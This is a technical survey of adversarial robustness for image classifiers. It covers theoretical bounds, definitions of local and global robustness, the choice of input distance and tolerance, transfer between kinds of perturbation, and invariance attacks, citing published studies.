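Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, proves that under the uniform distribution, learning rules like the one with 20 relevant bits takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of flips allowed, even if the learner can ask for true labels near its training examples. With a stronger kind of query, the learner asks whether its classifier matches the truth throughout a ball and gets a counterexample if it does not. If this ball is as large as the adversary's, robust learning becomes possible for any input distribution, though for some classes the number of queries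 has no limit.

### The hypercube bound

The theorem that about 1.17√n flips raise the error from 1% to 50% uses the error-region notion. Its proof depends on how fast the error region grows when we add every string within r flips of it. Among all sets of a given size, a Hamming ball, such as the set of all strings with fewer than k ones, grows the slowest.

For n = 10,000, a random string has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50. About 1% of strings have fewer than 4,884 ones. Every string with at most 5,000 ones lies within 117 flips of this set, and these make up slightly more than half of all strings. Any other error region of the same size spreads at least as fast. For large n, the number of flips that raises the error from μ to μ' is at most about

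r ≈ √n · (Φ⁻¹(μ') − Φ⁻¹(μ)) / 2,

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. Raising the error from 1% to 99% takes about 234 flips when n = 10,000. The bound that Diochnos and colleagues prove for every n is a little weaker, at 1.52√n flips to reach 50%, or 152 here.

Better ordinary accuracy gives little protection. By the same formula, cutting the initial error from 1% to 0.01% raises the number of flips needed to reach 50% error only from about 117 to 186. The result doesn't apply to a perfect classifier, which has no error region.

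The theorem can hold even when the adversary cannot change the model's answer. Suppose 99% of strings have the true label 0 and the classifier always answers 0. Its prediction-change risk is zero and its corrupted-instance risk stays at 1%, however many bits the adversary flips. But its error-region risk reaches 50% at 117 flips, because the flips change the true label while the answer stays the same. The attacks that made the subject famous instead change the model's answer while leaving the true label the same.

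The bound also doesn't carry over to natural images, which fill only a tiny and uneven part of the space of possible pixel values. The images that a model gets wrong could form a cluster far from all the others, and then small changes to the others would never reach it. Diochnos and colleagues say that neither their bounds nor any others proved by 2018 cover image distributions. They mention a possible way to extend the bounds, proposed by Fawzi and colleagues. If a smooth function turned simple random numbers into natural images, a bound for the random numbers might yield one for the images.

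### Can a model be robust at every input?

Local robustness is robustness at one given input, and global robustness is robustness at every input. Izza and Marques-Silva illustrate the difference in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* with a classifier of single numbers. They trained it on 0, 0.3 and 0.4 with label 0, and on 0.7 and 1 with label 1. The trained classifier outputs 1 for numbers from about 0.6946 upwards and 0 for numbers below that, so it labels all five examples correctly. It is locally robust at each example for any ε below 0.0054, the distance from 0.7 to the boundary. At 0.6946 it is not robust for any ε, because numbers just below get the other label, so it is not globally robust.

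Every classifier with touching class regions has inputs that lie within ε of an input with a different label. Hornischer (2026) proves this in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*. Two inputs with different labels, such as 0.4 and 0.7, can be joined by a chain in which each input is within ε of the next. For ε = 0.1, the chain can be 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7. If the classifier were constant on every ball of radius ε, each input in the chain would get the same label as the next, so 0.4 and 0.7 would have the same label, which they don't. On a connected input space, therefore, only a classifier that gives every input the same label is globally robust.

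This argument rules out global robustness under the prediction-change notion, and therefore under the corrupted-instance notion too. Under the error-region notion, however, a perfect classifier is robust everywhere, even if the true classes touch.

The classifier must also be required to be robust at every input in the chain. Hornischer considers only realistic images, and assumes that one can gradually turn any of them into any other through realistic images. If realistic images instead fall into clusters more than ε apart, a classifier can give each cluster its own label and be robust at every realistic image. Gourdeau thinks the classes of CIFAR-10 are generally separated in this way, but is less sure about handwritten digits.

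Izza and Marques-Silva allow every possible input, realistic or not. They ran a verifier on two copies of a network to search for two inputs within ε of each other that get different labels. For three of five image networks, the verifier found such a pair in under a minute, even at ε = 0.001. For the other two, it ran out of time. They conclude that any verdict of robustness from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural-network verifiers, must be incorrect. This conclusion is too strong, because a proof that a network is robust at a given test image remains valid for that image even if inputs near the decision boundary get different labels. Their result shows only that robustness at the tested images does not imply robustness at all inputs.

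### Asking for less than global robustness

The usual solution is to require robustness only at data points. Izza and Marques-Silva object that a guarantee for a fixed list of inputs is of little use, since nobody would need machine learning if the inputs were known in advance. Robust accuracy instead estimates how often the model will be robust at new inputs from the same source. They also object that inputs in use may come from a different source from the data, and that an unlikely input is still possible. This second objection applies to robust accuracy too.

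The classifier can also abstain. The baseline in *Playing it Safe* (2019) abstains on every input within a set distance of the decision boundary. With a distance of 0.05, the classifier of single numbers would abstain between about 0.645 and 0.745, and no input with label 0 would lie within 0.1 of an input with label 1. An adversary can still turn an answer into an abstention, so the method helps only if abstaining is acceptable. For neural networks, computing the distance to the boundary is generally infeasible, so *Playing it Safe* runs an attack on each input and abstains if the attack changes the label. This version has no guarantee, because the attack can miss a nearby input with a different label.

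*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) proves a hardness result for classifiers that must always answer, then obtains a guarantee by allowing abstention. Its classifier compares inputs by the features that a network computes from them. It gives each input the label of the nearest training example, or answers "don't know" if that example is too far away.

A classifier that abstains can give up correct answers. In the example, it would now refuse to answer at 0.7, which it used to get right. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves a trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness, whichever region of abstention one chooses. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) penalizes rejection in its score. Rejecting an unaltered input counts as a full error, and the penalty for rejecting an altered input may shrink as the change grows,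 since refusing a heavily altered input is more reasonable.

The remaining option is to tolerate wrong labels on a few nearby inputs. Wang and colleagues replace the worst case in the ball with the probability that a randomly altered input gets the wrong label, averaged over inputs. They describe a medical network that withstands every permitted change on 80% of scans but often fails under random noise on the rest. If noise is the only threat, they would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random changes overall. They present their measure as a complement to worst-case robustness.

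Mu and Lim discuss a related definition, under which a model is robust at x if at most a share κ of the neighbours get a wrong label, where κ is below one half. Suppose κ is 10% for the classifier of single numbers, with neighbours up to 0.1 away. At 0.78, about 7% of the neighbours get the label 0, so the model passes, although it fails the worst-case test. The share is 47% at 0.7 and one half at the boundary, so no permitted κ makes this classifier robust at every input. A probabilistic guarantee therefore has to allow for some inputs that fail the test, as well as some neighbours that get a wrong label. Mu and Lim also note that testers cannot be certain of the share from a finite sample, so they need a further tolerance for the chance that their estimate is wrong.

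### Hornischer's no-go result

Hornischer asks whether a better definition of robustness could avoid the problem, and proves a theorem that does not depend on any particular definition. It concerns trustworthy behaviours of a model, such as "labels the input as a 2", and rests on four principles:

- Factivity: if a model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour.
- Robustness: whenever a model shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly.
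- Countermodels: if a model does not always show a trustworthy behaviour, there is some input at which it robustly does not show it. For "labels the input as a 2", a black image might do.
- Moore-closure: if a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the model's resistance to being tricked into it. The model resists at an input if it already shows the behaviour there, or robustly does not.

Together these imply that trustworthy behaviours have no decision boundaries, which means that if a model shows such a behaviour at some input similar to x, it shows it at all inputs similar to x. In outline, suppose a model does not label x as a 2 but does label a similar input as a 2. Then it fails to resist at x. By Moore-closure, resistance is trustworthy, so by Countermodels there is an input z at which the model robustly fails to resist. Robust failure at z means that no input similar to z is labelled as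 a 2, but failure at z means that some similar input is, which is a contradiction.

Any non-trivial notion of robustness must therefore violate at least one of the four principles. A fixed ε satisfies them all, so it leads to the trivial result of the chain argument. Hornischer considers a fixed ε too strong a requirement to impose at every input.

Letting the radius depend on the input avoids triviality, but the resulting condition is too weak and allows countermodels. For example, a network might answer "stop sign" whenever its computed probability is above 0.9. Because the probability changes continuously with the input, a probability of 0.9001 stays above 0.9 for small enough changes. Every such network would therefore count as robust in recognising stop signs, however badly it was trained, even if the radius were smaller than a computer can represent.

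Hornischer considers a probabilistic definition a promising middle course. It requires that most of the similar inputs, weighted by how similar they are, show the behaviour. This definition must also give up Countermodels to avoid triviality, and Hornischer leaves open whether it is satisfactory. One difficulty is that two behaviours can each be probable enough to count as robust while their combination is not.

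## Measuring change in the input

For images, researchers usually want a small input distance to mean that a person would still see the same thing. The assumption of truth proximity, that no permitted change alters the correct label, depends on how well the distance tracks human judgement. Norms are easy to compute but track it poorly. A model that withstands changes under one norm also often fails under another.

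### What each norm lets an adversary do

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Under an L0 limit of 30, the adversary can set any 30 of these numbers to anything in that range. (Some papers count pixels instead, so recolouring one pixel may count as 1 or as 3.) An L2 limit of 0.5 caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the adversary can change one value by 0.5, 25 values by 0.1 each, or all 3,072 by 0.009 each. Under an L∞ limit of 8/255, the adversary can change every value by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

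For a change r to a list of n numbers, the norms are related by

‖r‖∞ ≤ ‖r‖₂ ≤ ‖r‖₁ ≤ √n ‖r‖₂ ≤ n ‖r‖∞.

The first three are equal if only one number changes, and the last three are equal if all the numbers change by the same amount. For the photograph, √n is about 55.4, so an L∞ radius of 8/255 permits L2 changes of up to 55.4 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. The usual L2 radius in benchmarks on these images is 0.5, so the L∞ ball reaches more than three times as far as the L2 ball in some directions. But it doesn't contain the L2 ball, which includes changes of 0.5 to a single value, about 16 times the L∞ limit of 8/255.

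The inequalities guarantee that robustness in one norm gives some robustness in the other, but not much. A model robust within an L∞ radius of 8/255 is also robust within an L2 radius of 8/255, or about 0.03. A model robust within an L2 radius of 0.5 is also robust within an L∞ radius of 0.009, or about 2.3/255. Whether robustness extends beyond these radii depends on the model.

L∞ is popular partly because of an argument about digital cameras, which round brightness to a fixed number of levels and so lose very small changes. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls L∞ a "reasonable but arbitrary choice" on this basis, arbitrary because people also notice how many pixels have changed. The argument also applies only to tiny radii. With 256 levels, rounding removes changes of less than half a step, and a radius of 8/255 is 16 times that.

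### Where norms and human judgement disagree

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue that the usual norm limits on distance are neither necessary nor sufficient for similarity, because some images outside a limit look like the original and some images within it don't.

Shifts and rotations show that two images can look alike to a person even when the norm of their difference is large. If an image consists of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide and alternately black and white, shifting it by one pixel swaps black and white everywhere. This is the largest possible change in every norm, but a person sees the same stripes. Real photographs behave similarly. Sharif and colleagues measured two slightly rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images that fool a classifier, including a horse classified as a "truck". Both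 images were at an L2 distance of at least 15.83 from their originals, about nine times the largest L2 change that an L∞ radius of 8/255 permits.

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let an adversary rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its width and height. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell from 93% to 3%, and that of a classifier adversarially trained under an L∞ limit fell from 80% to 6%. On handwritten digits, the L∞-trained classifier did worse under the same attack than the ordinary one, with 1% accuracy compared with 26%. Cropping at the edges doesn't explain the failures, because an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy still fell to 7% when a black border was added so that no part of the picture was lost.

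However, a shift can change an image's correct label, so whether to permit one depends on the task. In SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, the label is the digit in the centre, and other digits are often visible beside it. Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, point out that two SVHN images can differ only by a shift of a few pixels and still have different labels.

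Sharif and colleagues tested whether a small norm is sufficient by asking 399 people to label digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Some saw the originals, others saw versions altered to fool a neural network, and others saw versions altered by a similar amount to fool people as well. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Limit on the change | Original | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
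|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (photographs) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 (photographs) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the L0 test, a member of the team edited the digits by hand until the network misread them, changing about 4.5% of the pixels on average, and people then misread nearly all of them too. The L2 and L∞ results are harder to apply to current work because the limits were so loose. An L2 distance of 6 is 12 times the usual benchmark radius, and an L∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that a lower limit might be sufficient, but adversarial training with too loose a limit can teach a model to give labels that people would consider wrong.

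Which norm looks worst depends on the example. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) searched MNIST for pairs of digits that are close together but have different labels. He found a 3 and a 7 that differ in only 63 pixels, and a 7 and a 9 with an L2 distance of 3.21. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 gives an L2 distance of 8.4, although the digit usually stays readable. So under L0, L1 and L2, the noisy copy is further from the original than some digits are from a digit with a different label. L∞ gets the order right, giving 0.3 for the noise and almost 1 for each pair. Goodfellow notes that L0 and L1 can do better than L∞ in other examples.

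Measures designed to follow human perception can fail as well. Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and gives a score of at most 1. Sharif and colleagues found two pictures of different animals that scored 0.89, while one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it scored only 0.77. A picture of a horse and its rotated copy scored 0.36. Combining two measures does not necessarily help. Requiring an image to pass both tests excludes every similar image that either test rejects, while requiring it to pass only one admits every dissimilar image that either test accepts.

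### Alternatives to norm balls

A metric has three properties: the distance is zero only between identical inputs, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third input is never shorter. The L0 count, L1, L2 and L∞ all qualify. A neighbourhood can be any set of inputs, but defining it with a metric gives it a radius, so we can look for the smallest change that causes a failure. The third property lets a guarantee at one input cover nearby inputs. If a model gives one label everywhere within ε of x, it gives the same label everywhere within ε − t of any input at distance t from x.

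Rotations and translations form a set described by three numbers: an angle a and shifts s and t. If the centre of the image is at (0, 0), the pixel at (u, v) moves to

(u cos a − v sin a + s, u sin a + v cos a + t).

For CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues let the angle a range from −30 to 30 degrees and the shifts s and t from −3 to 3 pixels. They interpolate brightness where a pixel lands between grid positions and fill empty areas with black. The neighbourhood contains every image that these settings can produce. With only three numbers to vary, it's practical to try a grid of 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 combinations. Following the gradient works badly because the loss rises and falls many times as the angle and shifts change. A gradient search reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 63%, ten random tries reduced it to 20%, and the grid reduced it to 3%.

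The Wasserstein distance measures how much work it takes to turn one image into another by moving brightness between pixels. Scale both images so that their brightness values add up to 1, and let Πᵢⱼ be the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j and cᵢⱼ the distance between those pixels. Then

W(x, x') = min Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼcᵢⱼ over all Π ≥ 0 with Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ and Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ = x'ⱼ.

The 1-Wasserstein distance is a true metric on images scaled to the same total brightness. Shifting a digit one pixel to the right gives a distance of 1, however many pixels change value, provided none of the digit leaves the frame. Moving a tenth of the brightness by ten pixels also gives a distance of 1, though the result could look very different. Because of the scaling, the distance ignores changes in overall brightness. It also takes a lot of computation. For 784 pixels, the minimisation has 784² = 614,656 unknowns, and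 an attack has to deal with this problem each time it checks whether the altered image is still inside the ball.

A learned perceptual distance compares what a neural network computes from two images. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use

d(x, x') = ‖φ(x) − φ(x')‖₂,

where φ(x) lists the values that the network's internal units take on x, after normalisation. Two different images can produce the same list, so this may be only a pseudometric, which means that different inputs can be at distance zero. The neighbourhood has no simple shape, and staying inside it takes a search of its own. The measure also relies on a neural network to judge similarity, and an adversary may find images for which that network's judgement is wrong.

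A patch attack, such as a sticker on a road sign, changes one region of an image as much as the attacker likes. Norm balls fit such attacks badly. An attacker in the physical world would have to alter everything in the camera's view to make a faint change to every pixel. *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) divides the pixels into m groups that do not overlap. The attacker chooses at most k groups and may change each by an L2 distance of up to ε. The neighbourhood is the set of all images these changes can produce.

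Checking every possible placement takes a lot of computation because there are so many. If a 28 by 28 image is cut into 49 squares, there are 49 ways to choose one square, 1,176 ways to choose two and 211,876 ways to choose four. Nakagawa and colleagues avoid checking each placement by using a larger set that is easier to handle, in which the L2 sizes of the changes to all the groups add up to at most kε. A model that is robust on the larger set is also robust against the patches. Dividing the image into fixed groups is a simplification, since a real sticker can lie across the edge between two groups.

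For other kinds of data, the main question is which inputs can exist at all. Izza and Marques-Silva require a changed input x' to satisfy an admissibility condition ξ(x') as well as lie in the ball.

In a table of loan applications, for example, ξ could require that yearly income be twelve times monthly income. An adversary in the plain ball could break this rule, so the model might fail only on applications that no one could submit. Someone has to write down every such rule, and Izza and Marques-Silva note that verifiers based on automated reasoning usually assume that all inputs are possible. This assumption is conservative, because a model that is robust on the whole ball is also robust on the feasible part.

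An adversary can change a malware file by any amount, as Carlini and colleagues observe, provided the program keeps its harmful behaviour, so a ball of fixed size can't contain all the allowed changes. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave the same, so researchers usually restrict the adversary to edits known to preserve behaviour, such as adding keywords to a PDF. Text has a similar problem, since replacing one word can preserve or reverse the meaning of a sentence.

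| Limit on the change | Metric or set | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| L0, L1, L2, L∞ | metric | poor match with human judgement |
| Rotation and translation | set | gradient search misses many failures |
| Wasserstein | metric, for images of equal total brightness | a large minimisation for each comparison |
| Learned perceptual distance | pseudometric in general | relies on another neural network |
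| Patches | set | many possible placements |
| Feasibility rules | set | people must find and write the rules |

### Robustness under one distance and failure under another

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against one kind of change and attacked them with others. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy under attack. Tramèr and Boneh limited changes to 4/255 in L∞ distance and 2000/255 (about 7.8) in L1 distance, and used the same rotations and translations as Engstrom and colleagues.

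| Trained against | No attack | L∞ | L1 | Rotation and translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| L∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.9% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | not reported |
| Rotation and translation | 94.9% | 0.0% | not reported | 82.5% |

Training against L1 helped a good deal against L∞, but training against L∞ helped much less against L1. Training against rotations gave no protection against L∞.

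On handwritten digits, Tramèr and Boneh could see why robustness to L∞ changes didn't carry over to L2 changes. Their L∞-trained network kept 91% accuracy at an L∞ radius of 0.3, but only 11% at an L2 radius of 2. Its first layer had learned to ignore brightness below a threshold. Most pixels in a digit image are black, and an L∞ adversary cannot brighten them enough to cross that threshold. An L2 adversary with a radius of 2 can turn four black pixels fully white, well above the threshold.

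They also proved that for some data no classifier can do well under both L∞ and L1. Their proof uses the kind of data in Dohmatob's example, with many weak features and one strong feature that equals the label 70% of the time. In that example, an L∞ adversary with ε = 0.08 could make the weak features point to the wrong label but could not reverse the strong one. An L1 adversary with ε = 2 can reverse the strong feature, since moving it from −1 to +1 is an L1 distance of exactly 2.

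Suppose an attacker applies the L∞ attack to inputs labelled +1 and the L1 attack to inputs labelled −1. In both cases the weak features point to −1, and the strong feature is +1 with a probability of 70%. The two groups of attacked inputs have the same distribution, so a classifier can't tell them apart, and any answer is wrong for one group. The same holds with the labels exchanged. The error rate averaged over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

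This data set is artificial, and real data are less extreme. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on the more damaging of the L∞ and L1 attacks for each image, and it kept 61.1% accuracy against an adversary who could choose either one. It could have kept 66.2% if robustness to one attack did not reduce robustness to the other. An adversary who combines two kinds of change can lower accuracy further. A classifier trained the same way against L∞ changes and rotations kept 65.7% accuracy when the adversary had to choose one of them, but 56.0% when the adversary could combine a weaker version of each.

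*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) examined the same question using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. According to Tramèr and Boneh, the models in that paper were also not robust to kinds of change not used in their training.

More recent work suggests that whether robustness to one kind of change transfers to another depends on the model and on the pair of changes. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trained models in 1,440 configurations against L∞ changes of 4/255, then tested them against L1 and L2 changes and ordinary corruptions such as blur and snow. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, often did best when first trained on a large labelled collection. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), training against Gabor noise (striped patterns) also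 helped against norm-limited changes and elastic distortions, but training against JPEG compression made models less robust to other changes.

*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, that had all been trained against L∞ changes. On average, their accuracy was 23.5 percentage points lower under the worst norm than under L∞, and they were weakest under L1. The direction of the drop agrees with Tramèr and Boneh's results, but its size is doubtful because *Auto-ART* reports the same 23.5 points for a single model. Any ranking of norms also depends on the radii, since even a fragile model looks robust under L1 if the L1 radius is small enough.

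### When the metric is unknown during training

One response would be to train a model that is robust under every plausible metric. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) constructs a task for which a small model can be robust under any one metric known before training, but not under all plausible metrics at once.

They use a weighted Hamming distance, which adds up a weight wᵢ for each feature i that the adversary changes:

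d(x, x') = Σᵢ wᵢ · [xᵢ ≠ x'ᵢ],

where the bracket is 1 if the two values differ and 0 otherwise. The total must stay below 1. A feature with weight 1 is therefore protected, because changing it alone uses up the whole budget. Each of the other features has a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of features. Choosing a metric amounts to choosing which features to protect.

In the simplest version, each input consists of three encrypted copies of its label, and each copy needs a different, very large key. The metric protects two copies and lets the adversary replace the third. A model with room for only one key can decrypt only one copy. If the metric is known during training, the model can store the key to a protected copy and will always be right. If the metric is chosen afterwards, the adversary can pick one that leaves this copy unprotected and replace it with an encryption of the wrong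 label, so the model gives the wrong answer. A model with all three keys can take a majority vote and is right under every metric, but it has to be three times as large.

The general theorem relies on standard types of cryptographic assumptions. A model of size ℓ is enough if the metric is known, and one of size nℓ is enough for every metric in the class. But if an efficient classifier uses a model smaller than nℓ/2, an adversary can choose a metric under which the classifier fails. The size limit is essential because, without it, a model could store all its training data until someone revealed the metric.

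The theorem rules out a general method that would produce, for every task, a compact classifier that is robust under many metrics. Such a classifier could still exist for natural images, because their labels aren't encrypted as they are in the construction. The metrics in the construction also differ more sharply than L1 and L2 do, since under each one some features can't be changed and others can change with almost no increase in distance.

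### The dispute over norm balls

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that few real attackers are restricted to a norm ball. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over. A spammer writes anything that will sell the product and get past the filter, rather than making invisible changes to a fixed message. Gilmer and colleagues want researchers to start from what a particular attacker can do and wants to achieve.

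Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* compares work on norms to looking for a lost key only under the streetlight. It adds that most defences reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs, which helps an attacker who tries such inputs until one fails. Tramèr and Boneh's results support this. Their L∞ training raised the error on unaltered photographs from 4.3% to 8.0%, so this attacker would need about half as many tries.

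Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits are "highly limited" as a description of real threats, but defend using them for two reasons. A norm ball is well defined, so researchers can test claims about it and make steady progress. And although robustness in a norm ball doesn't imply robustness to realistic attacks, they think a model that lacks the first will almost certainly lack the second.

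The second claim follows if the realistic attacker can make every change in the norm ball, because any failure inside the ball is then also a failure in the attacker's larger neighbourhood. Someone who uploads image files to a content filter can do this, since they control every pixel. The PDF attacker who can only add keywords cannot make every change in the ball, and neither can someone who can only apply a sticker.

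Tramèr and Boneh's rotation-trained models kept 94.6% accuracy on digits and 82.5% on photographs against rotations and translations, but both scored 0.0% against changes within L∞ limits. If the only threat is a badly aligned camera, the L∞ failure is little evidence of whether the model is safe to use. Carlini and colleagues could fairly answer that an attacker who can rotate a digital image can usually edit its pixels too. Their claim is therefore convincing for attackers with full control of the input, but not as a general rule.

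The sets for rotations and patches are as well defined as norm balls, but norm balls are more convenient. It is easy to check whether an input is in the ball, to move it back if it is not, and to follow a gradient in between. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, agree that norms are an inadequate measure of similarity, but hope that results from this simple setting will eventually apply to more realistic ones. The patch verifier of Nakagawa and colleagues gives some support to that hope. One of their methods encloses all the permitted patches in an L2 ball, so that existing verifiers for norm balls can handle them. But the ball also contains many changes that no patch could make, and they got tighter bounds from the set that kept the groups separate.

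## How large the input tolerance should be

After choosing an input distance, a tester has to choose the input tolerance ε, which can determine whether a model counts as robust. Researchers use several criteria to choose ε, and these often lead to different values.

### Grounds for choosing ε

The input tolerance was originally meant to be small enough that people wouldn't notice the change. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, lowers ε to 3/255 for greyscale tissue images so that the changes stay invisible and don't alter the correct label.

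No sharp threshold separates the changes people notice from those they miss. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers saw original and altered face photographs side by side. They picked out the altered one no better than chance at 4/255, but were right 88.3% of the time at 16/255. Researchers disagree about the values in between. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) shows its participants an image changed by 8/255 as an example of a highly altered one. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks models that read ballots, treats 8/255 as unnoticeable on a screen and 16/255 as unnoticeable on a physical ballot.

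Visibility also depends on the attack. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people had to pick the 20 most altered images out of 40, all attacked at a tolerance of 16/255. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from two others.

Sensor noise is another basis for choosing the tolerance. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) lists signal noise and weather among the sources of changed inputs. Suppose a camera adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2/255 to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph. The total change has an L2 size of about 0.43, and the largest change to a single value is typically about 7/255. A tolerance ε large enough to cover this noise also allows the worst pattern of the same size, which the camera will almost never produce.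 If noise is the only concern, a worst-case test at this ε is therefore much stricter than necessary.

ε can represent a real attacker's budget. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, a spammer stops altering a message once the alterations cost more than the message would earn. If a message earns 10 cents and each added word costs half a cent in lost replies, ε is 20 words. A budget doesn't limit edits to a digital image, because changing a pixel costs nothing.

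Many papers set the tolerance by convention. Mądry and colleagues allowed changes of 8 brightness steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 in 2017, and RobustBench uses the same 8/255, along with an L2 radius of 0.5. *SORA* keeps 8/255 for most of its data sets because earlier work used it. A shared value makes results comparable, but its use in earlier work isn't evidence that it suits any particular threat. Papers on handwritten digits have no single convention and use L∞ radii of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4.

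### What goes wrong at either extreme

If ε is too small, a model can pass without being usefully robust. With 256 brightness levels, an L∞ ball with a radius below 1/255 contains only the original image, so every model passes. Even at a larger ε, a model that passes may still fail on changes that exceed ε but preserve the label, such as the small shifts and rotations that defeated L∞-trained classifiers. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes carries over to large changes that preserve the label.

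If ε is too large, training for it can reduce accuracy. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), models trained at 8/255 were slightly less accurate on unaltered images than models trained at 4/255. A more basic problem is that the true class may change inside the ball, in which case a model that gives the same answer throughout the ball is wrong for some of the inputs in it.

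Under L∞, the upper limit on the tolerance is ε = 0.5 for pixel values between 0 and 1, because the adversary can then turn every pixel of any image to the same mid-grey. The model gives this grey image one label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy is at most 10%. At ε = 0.4, the adversary can raise a black pixel to 0.4 and lower a white one to 0.6, which leaves a fifth of the original contrast.

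Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, make the argument precise. For an input x with true label c(x), let

ε*(x) = the smallest ‖r‖ for which x + r truly belongs to another class.

If a model gives one label throughout a ball with a radius above ε*(x), it mislabels some input in the ball. A radius below ε*(x) avoids this, but may leave out larger changes that any good model should ignore. In one example, a goldfinch in a photograph is replaced with a pineapple, at an L2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size is hardly visible. A radius above 19 requires the model to label the pineapple a goldfinch, while a smaller radius leaves out the harmless noise.

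No radius works in both cases unless inputs of the same class are always closer together than inputs of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure with this property is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a measure, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every input, because the nearest example would always have the right label.

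### Invariance attacks

An invariance attack changes an input's true class without changing the model's answer. That answer is then a mistake under the error-region notion, but it still counts as a success in robust accuracy.

Tramèr and colleagues built such attacks for handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, they found the closest image of a different digit, allowing for slight rotations or shifts, and changed the original to look more like it while staying within the limit. In the L0 version, they grouped the pixels that differed between the two images into clusters and changed only the clusters needed to turn one digit into the other. One team member also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

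Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label. The table gives the success rates of the automatic attacks and how often two models agreed with people's new labels. One model had no defence, and the other was adversarially trained at an L∞ radius of 0.3.

| Change | People agreed on a new label | Undefended model agreed with people | L∞-trained model agreed with people |
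|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| L∞ of 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| L∞ of 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The last two columns cover only images that people gave a new label, so their samples are small. Only the row for 0.3 tests the trained model at the radius it was trained for, and at that radius the model never predicted the new label. Editing the images by hand raised the success rate to 26% at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4.

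A proof of robustness does not prevent this. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model proven to give at least 87% of test digits their original labels under every L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples at that radius, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it covers only the original labels, which were no longer right for many of the changed digits.

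Tramèr and colleagues also trained models at L∞ radii from 0 to 0.4. Models trained at larger radii agreed with people less often on the invariance examples. Even those trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended model, so a small ε reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

A model trained at too large a radius can still do well on test data because the data contain few of the images that would expose the mistake. Suppose a feature x₁ is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign determines the true label. A second feature x₂ is +1 or −1 and nearly always matches the label in the collected data, though the two are unrelated in general. A classifier that uses only x₂ gives the same output under every L∞ change of up to 0.99 and is nearly always right on the test data. But a change of just over 0.5 to x₁ can reverse the true label without changing the classifier's output. In MNIST, the number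 of bright pixels plays a similar role to x₂, since it helps to identify an 8 even after changes of 0.4.

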